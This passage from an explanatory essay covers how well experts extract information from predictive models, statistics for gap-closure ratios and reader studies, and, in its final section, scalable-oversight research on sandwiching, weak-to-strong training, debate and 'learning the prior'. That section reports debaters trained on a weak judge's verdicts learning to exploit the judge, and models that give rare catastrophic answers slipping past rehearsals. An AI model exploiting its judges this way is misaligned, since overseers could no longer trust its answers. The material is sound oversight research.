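The researchers had chosen photographs so that the model would be right about exactly 75% of them. Copying every answer would therefore have scored 75%, almost the same as the ophthalmologists' 75.8%. But the ophthalmologists can't have copied every answer, because they would then have got every case wrong that the model got wrong, and their accuracy on those cases did not change significantly. Each condition had only 90 readings of those cases, so the 95% interval for the change extends about 15 points either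 way, and the ophthalmologists could have lost many correct answers without the study detecting it.

For mild retinopathy, which causes tiny and easily missed signs, the marked regions raised accuracy by another 11.6 points, and the ophthalmologists also worked faster. We would expect both results if the marks led them straight to the damage and they recognised it. But the accuracy gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the study had no arm that showed the marked regions without the model's answer.

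The unaided score may also be a poor baseline. Two-thirds of the photographs showed retinopathy, so someone who called every eye diseased would have scored 67%, more than the ophthalmologists did alone. The ophthalmologists may not have expected so many diseased eyes, and seeing the model's answers would have corrected that expectation. The published methods don't mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice could have contributed to the improvement.

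### Highlighting what people missed

Explanations usually show what mattered to the model, but Guo and colleagues tried highlighting what people had missed. They recruited 421 people online to guess the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. They disguised two features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales so that participants couldn't interpret them.

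Participants saw one of two models. They were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first used all six features and the second only the four that people could understand. The first therefore had more added value. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of explanation:

- **None.** The participant saw only the predicted price.
- **Ordinary.** A table showed how many dollars each feature had added to the prediction or taken off it.
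- **Ordinary with highlights.** The same table also highlighted features that gave the model a lot of information missing from people's guesses. The researchers had worked this out from the unaided guesses of an earlier group.

With the first model, people's error fell by 6.94 percentage points with highlights, 5.88 with the ordinary explanation, and 5.96 with no explanation. The ordinary explanation therefore had no measurable effect, while the highlights reduced error by about one additional point.

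With the second model, the highlights seem to have helped less than the other explanations. They cut the error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three kinds of explanation. If the groups were of similar size, the other two kinds averaged about 6.3. Averaged over both models, highlights were no better than the alternatives. They may be better only when the model provides a lot of information that people don't already have, which is the use Guo and colleagues intended. But the benefit with one model and the apparent disadvantage with the other need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

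Participants probably improved with the first model by deferring to it, not by extracting its information. If the table highlighted Feature X, they didn't know what it meant, so they couldn't weigh it themselves. They could only infer that the model used information they lacked, and move closer to its prediction. This deference is sensible, and it may satisfy an organisation that only wants better estimates. To test for extraction, the researchers could have asked participants to price new houses without the model.

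### Two explanations for weak results

When assistance barely improves on an expert's unaided judgement, she may have used good information badly, or the assistance may have given her little information she didn't already have. If she used the information badly, she needs training in how to use the model, or a rule for combining her judgement with the model's. If the assistance added little, the investigator needs a better explanation or a different model.

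For predictions, Agarwal and colleagues' results support the first explanation. The AI outperformed most radiologists, so its estimates must have been able to help most of them. In the researchers' statistical model, the benefit was lost because radiologists made errors when combining the AI's estimates with their own. The deepfake study also supports this explanation, because people who saw the model's predictions gained much less from them than they could have.

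For explanations, the second account is at least as plausible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman separate three quantities that most studies run together:

- the predictive value of all the inputs
- the inputs' added value to people's existing judgements
- how much people actually improve when they see the explanation

Only an experiment on people can measure the third, but the first two limit how large it can be. If the inputs hardly predict the outcome, or experts already use nearly everything in them, no explanation of those inputs can help much.

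The researchers tested the approach on a medical decision using hospital records and chest X-rays. An ideal user with all the inputs would do about 25% better than one who knew only the base rate. An ideal user who saw only the explanation would gain much less, for all four common kinds of explanation tested. Showing a similar patient was more informative than scoring the importance of each feature, but it still left out most of the useful information in the inputs.

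Those explanations may still be useful to a doctor. An arrow pointing at a tumour contains very little information without the scan, but it could be all that a hurried radiologist needs. Such an explanation helps only if she can recognise the evidence once she looks at it. If she can't, because nobody has taught her the cue or because it is too faint to see, she still has to decide whether to believe the model, just as she would with the bare answer.

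## Calculating the share of the gap closed

An investigator who has tested experts with more time, with teaching and with assistance can calculate how much of the original gap each remedy closed. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the expert's answers had a predictive value of 0.0192 and the model's had a predictive value of 0.0386. Suppose the expert then takes two more tests without seeing the model's output. The new scores, like the rest of the example, are invented.

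| | Predictive value | Share of the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at normal speed | 0.0192 | |
| Expert with unlimited time | 0.0290 | Time closes 50.6% |
| The same, after teaching | 0.0330 | Teaching closes another 20.6% |
| Model | 0.0386 | 28.8% remains |

Each share is the improvement in the expert's predictive value divided by the original gap, which is 0.01937 before rounding. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that AI researchers use the same ratio, called "performance gap recovered", to measure how much a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. The ratio also resembles completeness, the measure used for theories of how people make up sequences of coin flips, except that completeness divides by the best achievable improvement instead of the gap between the expert and the model. An expert who closes 100% of the gap has matched the model but may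 still be missing information that the model also misses.

The remaining 28.8% includes cues that nobody taught the expert, cues that she learned badly and any inconsistency left in her judgements, so it doesn't measure only what she is unable to see.

The shares also depend on which cases are used. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, found that the same theory's completeness varied with the experiments they tested it on. The test after teaching has to use new cases, so the investigator should assign cases to the tests at random and score the model on all of them. Otherwise, if the second set is easier, the teaching could appear to have worked when it hadn't.

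### Which remedy gets the credit

Extra time accounts for 50.6% of the gap in the table partly because it was added first. Suppose teaching the expert first, while she still worked at normal speed, would have raised her predictive value to 0.0280, because knowing what to look for makes searching faster. Teaching would then close 45.4% of the gap, and extra time would close only another 25.8%. The total is 71.2% in either order.

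*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the Shapley value for a similar problem, dividing credit among several signals. A signal's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the signals could be added. Applied to the two remedies, this method gives 38.2% to time and 33.0% to teaching. Calculating these figures also requires testing experts who have had the lesson but no extra time.

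### When the expert can see the model's answer

Suppose the expert works at normal speed but can see the model's answer, and her predictive value reaches 0.0350. That closes 81.6% of the gap, more than time and teaching together. But she could get the same score by copying the model on a random five-sixths of cases and giving her own answer on the rest. Without an unaided test or the trial arms that detect copying, the 81.6% doesn't show that she extracted anything from the inputs.

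### What the model still adds

The second way to measure closure is by how much the model's answer still adds to the expert's judgement. When the expert worked at normal speed, it added 0.0243. If it adds only 0.0150 when the expert has unlimited time, the extra time has closed 0.0093 of the 0.0243 gap, or 38%.

The model's predictive value hasn't changed, so the fall means that more of its information now appears in the expert's own answers.

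| | Normal speed | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Model adds to the expert | 0.0243 | 0.0150 |
| Expert adds to the model | 0.0049 | 0.0054 |
| Score gap (the difference) | 0.0194 | 0.0096 |

The 38% is lower than the 50.6% mainly because it is a share of a larger amount. The initial score gap (0.0194) was smaller than the model's initial added value (0.0243) because the expert used some information that the model's predictions lacked. Dividing her improvement of 0.0098 by 0.0243 instead of 0.0194 lowers the share to 40%. The other two points come from excluding the 0.0005 of her improvement that came from information the model didn't provide.

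The two measures can differ far more than this. If the expert used her extra time to find cues that the model ignores, she could match the model's score while the model still added the full 0.0243 to her judgement. She would have closed 100% of the score gap without absorbing any of the predictive information the model adds.

The share of the score gap is therefore the right figure for a hospital that wants to know whether its experts, working without the model, could predict as well as it does. The share absorbed shows whether experts can extract what the model found. A hospital deciding whether to keep showing the model's output to trained experts needs only the 0.0150 that the model still adds. Neither share works if experts can see the model's answers while predicting, because copying every answer would close the whole score gap and reduce the model's added value to zero.

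### How uncertain the share is

Suppose the expert's improvement of 0.0098 has a standard error of 0.0030 and the gap of 0.0194 has one of 0.0035. If the two errors are independent, the usual approximation for a ratio, called the delta method or Taylor method, gives the share a standard error of

0.506 × √((0.0030/0.0098)² + (0.0035/0.0194)²) = 0.18.

The 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 86%, so time could explain a small part of the gap or nearly all of it, even though the result looked precise to a tenth of a percent.

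The errors aren't independent, because the investigator subtracts the same normal-speed score to get both the improvement and the gap. If the experts happened to do badly in that first test, both figures will be too large, and part of the error cancels when she divides one by the other. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) gives the version of the formula that allows for this by subtracting 2ρ(0.0030/0.0098)(0.0035/0.0194) under the square root, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0.5 narrows the interval to between 24% and 77%. The investigator has to estimate the correlation from the data, because it also depends on whether the experts and the model did badly on the same cases.

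A small gap causes a worse problem. In CAMELYON16, the best algorithm led the hurried pathologists by only 0.027 in AUC on the larger metastases, and the unhurried pathologist led them by 0.030. The extra time therefore closed 111% of the gap on those slides, but a few slides could change that figure completely. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) includes a similar case with language models. The weak model got 11.4% of problems right, and the strong model's ceiling was 19.6%. The strong model's accuracy ranged from 12.0% to 21.8% depending on how it was trained on the weak model's answers, so the share of the gap recovered ranged from 7% to 127%.

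Franz recommends Fieller's method, which avoids dividing, when the denominator might be near zero. The investigator keeps every share s for which the improvement minus s times the gap does not differ significantly from zero. In the example, with independent errors, this gives an interval of 19% to 96%. The interval extends further upwards because the true gap may be smaller than the measured one.

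If the improvement were 0.0020 and the gap 0.0050, with the same standard errors, Fieller's method would not exclude any share. The delta method would still give an interval, from −90% to 170%, but Franz cites a proof that any method which always gives finite limits can be badly overconfident. He also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because this selection can make the stated confidence level far too high. The investigator should report the improvement and the gap whether or not the ratio's interval is finite.

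### Resampling readers and cases

The standard errors have to account for chance variation in both who the readers were and which cases they read. Multi-reader multi-case analysis, the standard approach to reader studies, does this. It also accounts for the tendency of readings by the same person, or of the same case, to be right or wrong together. According to *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration, the results then apply to the wider populations of readers and cases. The R Project's free *iMRMC* software can run these analyses, even when some readers skipped some cases.

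For an unusual quantity such as a share of a gap, resampling is often easier. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes a method that draws readers and cases separately:

1. Draw as many readers as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the cases in the same way. If a reader comes up twice and a case three times, that reader's judgement of that case counts six times.
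3. Keep all of a reader's tests together, along with the model's answers for the chosen cases, and recalculate the improvement, the gap and the model's added value.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and use the spread of the results to estimate the standard errors and their correlation.

In step 3, the investigator must refit the rules that turn judgements into forecasts. When she splits the data for fitting and testing, she must keep all copies of a case on the same side of the split, or she will test the rules on cases she also used to fit them.

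Resampling individual readings instead, as if they were independent, can make the standard error far too small. Suppose eight readers judge the same 200 cases and are right 80% of the time. Readers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and differences in difficulty between cases account for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.16. The true standard error of the average accuracy is 2.6 points. Resampling single readings would give about 1.0, and resampling readers and cases separately would give about 2.7. Owen cites a proof that no resampling method is exactly right for such data, but his method usually overstates the standard error slightly. With only two or three readers, it can understate how much readers vary.

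*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method works in large samples for smooth functions of the data as well as for averages. A ratio is smooth only while its denominator stays away from zero, so when the gap is small the investigator should resample the quantity in Fieller's test rather than the ratio.

### More readers or more cases

Extra readers reduce the uncertainty from differences between readers, and extra cases reduce the uncertainty from differences between patients, so adding more of one can't make up for having too few of the other. The table continues the example of the eight readers.

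| Readers | Cases | Standard error of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 2.6 points |
| 16 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 8 | 400 | 2.2 points |
| No limit | 200 | 1.7 points |
| 8 | No limit | 1.8 points |

For the same reason, *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* warns that when many people respond to one fixed set of items, recruiting more people may never bring the chance of detecting a real effect close to 100%. This limit is especially important for the score gap because the model is effectively a single reader, and adding people does not reduce the uncertainty in its score.

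Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many cases a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 between two kinds of MRI scan. They used results from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta in both kinds of scan from 114 patients. The planned study would need 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough.

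A study with five readers would need only 126 cases if its conclusion had to hold for just those five people. Hillis and Schartz advise limiting the conclusion to the readers studied whenever there are fewer than four. A study of two radiologists can still show what those two could extract, which may be enough to prove that at least one person can extract the information.

When the same readers take both tests, as in a crossover trial, their differences in skill cancel out. Differences in how much they improve remain, and these may be large after teaching if only some readers learn the cue.

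Most reader studies are too small to estimate the share of the gap closed precisely. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study as having 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it. Halving the width of the uncertainty interval takes about four times as many readers and four times as many cases.

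### Verdicts to write down before the data arrive

With an interval as wide as 15% to 86%, an investigator could call the same result either a success or a failure for extra time. She should therefore decide beforehand what each result will mean, starting with the smallest change that would matter. In this table, that change is 0.0020, about a tenth of the original gap. All intervals are 95% intervals.

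| Verdict | What the data must show |
|---|---|
| No gap worth explaining | The whole interval for the score gap is below 0.0020 |
| Time is enough | With unlimited time, the whole interval for the remaining gap is below 0.0020 |
| Can extract at least part | On new cases, without help, the model's added value has fallen by more than 0.0020 across the whole interval |
| Cannot extract under these conditions | There is a clear gap, and after time and teaching the whole interval for that fall is below 0.0020 |
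| Not shown | Anything else, including gains that appear only with the model's answer on view |

The verdict "cannot extract" needs further support, because a bad lesson would give the same result. The experts' scores should have levelled off with both time and practice. The same kind of lesson should have taught them another cue of similar strength that people are known to see. They should also do no better than guessing when choosing between images that differ only in the sign, over enough pairs to reveal a useful skill. If any of this evidence is missing, the verdict is "not shown". Even with all of it, "cannot extract" applies only to the lessons and image tools that the investigator tried.

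Suppose the fall of 0.0093 in the model's added value with unlimited time has a standard error of 0.0030. Its interval runs from 0.0034 to 0.0152, so these experts can extract at least part of what the model found. If teaching then lowers the added value by another 0.0040, with the same standard error, the interval for teaching runs from −0.0019 to 0.0099. The lesson may have had no effect or worked very well, so the verdict on teaching is "not shown". Hillis and Schartz describe the same problem in the MRI study, where the interval for the difference in AUC ran from just below zero to 0.088. Someone who considered a difference of 0.08 important could not conclude that there was one or rule it out.

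Showing that experts cannot extract the predictive information takes a much larger study. Even if the measured fall were zero, its standard error would have to be about 0.0010 for the whole interval to stay below 0.0020. That is a third of the standard error in the example, so the study would need about nine times as many readers and nine times as many cases.

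## Tests in which the judge cannot check the answer

Every test described so far compares someone's judgements with known outcomes. But a person sometimes has to decide whether to believe a model when no outcome is available, for example when the model has forecast events that are years away or written a million lines of code that nobody can review. Without outcomes, an investigator can't calculate added value or the share of a gap that a remedy closed, and the person can't learn from her mistakes.

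AI alignment researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that have information or abilities their supervisors lack. To simulate this problem, they choose questions with known answers and withhold the answers from a judge, who must decide what to believe with an AI system's help. The judge is a person or a weaker model standing in for one.

### Sandwiching

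In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried out sandwiching, a design Cotra had proposed the year before. It is called that because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, whose answers serve only to score the result.

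The researchers simplified the design by using published test answers instead of live experts. Participants chatted with a language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had specialised exam questions, and the other had questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Both groups then answered another 100 questions alone.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
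|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between non-experts and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. As in the bird experiment, people with the model did better than people or the model alone, so they weren't just copying its answers at random. Some checked the model by asking about each answer option in a fresh conversation to see whether it contradicted itself, and others asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

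The scores are out of date, since the model is from 2022. The participants' confidence still matters, because a judge who doesn't know the outcomes has little else to rely on. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier than the real problem by showing participants the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They also dropped one person from each group of five for scoring too well without the model (84% and 89%). The design requires participants to be less accurate than the model, but dropping the strongest ones makes it harder to see cases in which the model's help does no good.

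### Performance gap recovered

Another kind of rehearsal replaces the human supervisor with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers, then trained a much larger one on the small model's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is

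performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

This is the same kind of ratio as the share of the score gap closed, but each part of it means something different.

| | Share of the score gap closed | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the scale | The expert's first score | The small model's score |
| Who or what improves | The same expert, after more time or teaching | The large model, trained on the small model's answers |
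| Top of the scale | The model's score | The large model's score after training on correct answers |

The small model does not improve during the experiment. A high figure therefore means that poor supervision can bring out abilities a large model already has, but not that the supervisor could tell which of the large model's answers are right.

Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. They recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions. Results were poor when GPT-4 had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what supervisors of AI systems do.

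The researchers give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder. It may imitate its human supervisors' errors better than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also seen plenty of human-level work in its training data, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes an image-recognition test in which the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the large model.

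### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model had the story, and each argued for one of two answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the answers and the arguments. A program marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

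| Correct answers | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge who has the story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

For the model judges, debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between judging without the story and judging with it, and consultancy closed about 13%. The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, which have no opposing debater to raise objections.

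But these judges lacked the inputs. Only the debaters had that information, and part of the judge's task was to get it from them through quotations that a program had checked. A radiologist, by contrast, has the whole scan but can't tell whether a texture means cancer, and no program can check a claim about that for her.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the judge lacked an article that the debaters had, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it never did as well as giving the judge the article. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

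The researchers note that consultancy is a weak standard of comparison, because half of the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. They therefore also let consultants choose their answer. Judges were then equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In debates where the model also chose its answer, judges were much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly.

This result is worrying for ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one assistant's answer is in a consultancy, with no opponent to raise objections.

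### Debates with newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem. Another copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

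The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. The judge gets one F1 score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of those answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1, in points |
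|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough.

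*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with human judges, who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and assessed factual claims about it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A consultant who disagreed with the judge's initial belief lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%, and the drop was largest among judges with mainstream views, from 65.5% to 52.6%.

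In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

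The title claims more than these figures support. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition, so the 95% interval for the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68% and includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The debate group also started about 10 points below the consultancy group, so part of its rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. The evidence is stronger if we include the people who read a debate before discussing it in groups. Across both sets, 61.3% were right after reading, clearly above chance. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, so confidence was informative but, as in Bowman's experiment, too high.

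Model judges without help were already right about most of the same statements, and debate did little to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An investigator who substitutes models for human judges could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much debate helps people.

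### Writing down what the model knows

A debate produces a verdict on one question at a time. The alternative is to give the person the model's background knowledge, so she can make the predictions herself. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed searching for a text, Z, that would give her this knowledge.

The search uses past cases with known answers. A person who reads Z estimates the probability of each possible answer, y, to each past question, x. She also judges how plausible Z is before seeing any data, which is its prior. The best text is the one that maximises

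log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum covers the correct answers to all the past questions. People can't read every candidate text and answer billions of questions, so a model learns to imitate their judgements and does most of the work. People then use the winning text to predict new cases whose answers nobody knows.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains the idea with dog photographs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A neural network trained on the labelled photographs might learn that white pixels mean husky, a rule that would fit those photographs perfectly but fail on huskies on grass.

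Suppose there are 20 labelled photographs of huskies and ten possible breeds. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Text | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 1 | 0.1 | 0 − 46.1 = −46.1 |
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | 0.01 | 0.9 | −4.6 − 2.1 = −6.7 |
| "A husky is any dog photographed on snow" | 0.00001 | 0.9 | −11.5 − 2.1 = −13.6 |

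The last two texts fit the photographs equally well. The first of them wins because people know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground it stands on. A reader of that text will also recognise a husky on grass.

The retina researchers studied a network, wrote down cues and taught them to ophthalmologists. Christiano's proposal is similar, but it would automate the search for what to teach and score each candidate lesson by how well people predict with it. Barnes calls it a research proposal rather than an algorithm because several parts may not work.

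**The text may be too long.** Christiano considers texts of trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, reading a trillion words nonstop would take about 7,600 years. He suggests letting two models debate what the text implies and quote only the relevant parts, or giving the reader the kind of help described in HCH. The method would then depend on debate working. In a later discussion of the essay, he was less optimistic about very large texts and thought that the text might have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network.

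**The knowledge may not fit into words.** People learn to recognise dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and Barnes doubts that text could convey what a model has learned about protein folding. She suggests labelling parts of the network, for example "this part detects pointed ears". But the labels could be false, since calling a snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs as well as the correct label would. Someone would have to notice that the detector does not respond to ears or fur.

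**A good text may be hard to find.** Training a neural network means making many small changes to its numbers, each in a direction that improves the score. Words can't be adjusted this way, so searching for a good text could be much harder than training an ordinary model. Barnes suggests having people propose texts and training a model to imitate their proposals.

**The text may persuade without being true.** The score rewards texts that people find plausible. Suppose a skilful writer defends the snow rule so well that people give it a prior of 0.1. Its total becomes −4.4, and it beats the true description. One labelled photograph of a husky on grass would correct this. If readers of the snow text gave that photograph a 1% chance of being a husky, the snow text would fall to −9.0, against −6.8 for the true description. Without such a photograph, the only safeguard is the readers' scepticism,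 and a search through millions of texts will tend to find the ones that overcome it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides some evidence about how far that scepticism can be trusted. It compared how well language models and people persuade others of true and false claims. Arguing for a true claim helped the models less than it helped people. When listeners started with low confidence, the models were as persuasive about falsehoods as about truths. The models were relatively less persuasive about falsehoods when listeners were already confident of the truth, but listeners seldom were. Listeners gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

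### From known answers to unknown ones

If judges can't pick out a model's mistakes in a rehearsal, which uses questions that experts can answer, there is little reason to rely on the same judges and method for questions that nobody can answer. A successful rehearsal shows that the method worked with particular judges, questions and models. Extending that result to unanswerable questions requires assuming that the differences don't matter, and nobody can test that assumption directly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this difficulty is inherent, because people struggle to evaluate exactly the tasks for which they need such methods.

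One difference is the size of the gap between judge and model. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that every oversight method they tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. An investigator can check for this decline by repeating a rehearsal with increasingly strong models. If the judges' accuracy falls across the models she can test, she shouldn't expect it to hold steady with stronger ones.

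Most of these experiments used models without further training, but developers want to train models on judges' verdicts, which rewards whatever the judge approves. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A method that works with a debater that hasn't been trained this way therefore needs to be tested again after such training.

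Rare failures are hard to rule out even if the rehearsal questions are a fair sample of the real ones. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo raised the possibility of a model that gives a catastrophic answer very rarely. If it does so once in 10,000 questions on average, a rehearsal with 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Over the next 10,000 questions, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is 63%.

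Investigators can make rehearsals more like the real problem by withholding the correct answers from judges and including arguments designed to mislead. They can also have judges practise on a different task, then commit to a method before the scored questions begin. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has a suitable design, in which each person judges one debate and some debates contain devices, such as jargon or length, that might favour one side whether or not it is right.

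Some outcomes also become known only later. A five-year forecast can be checked when the five years are over, and a patient whose scan a model flagged today can be checked for cancer in two years. If judges record their verdicts and confidence now, investigators can score them once the outcomes are known.
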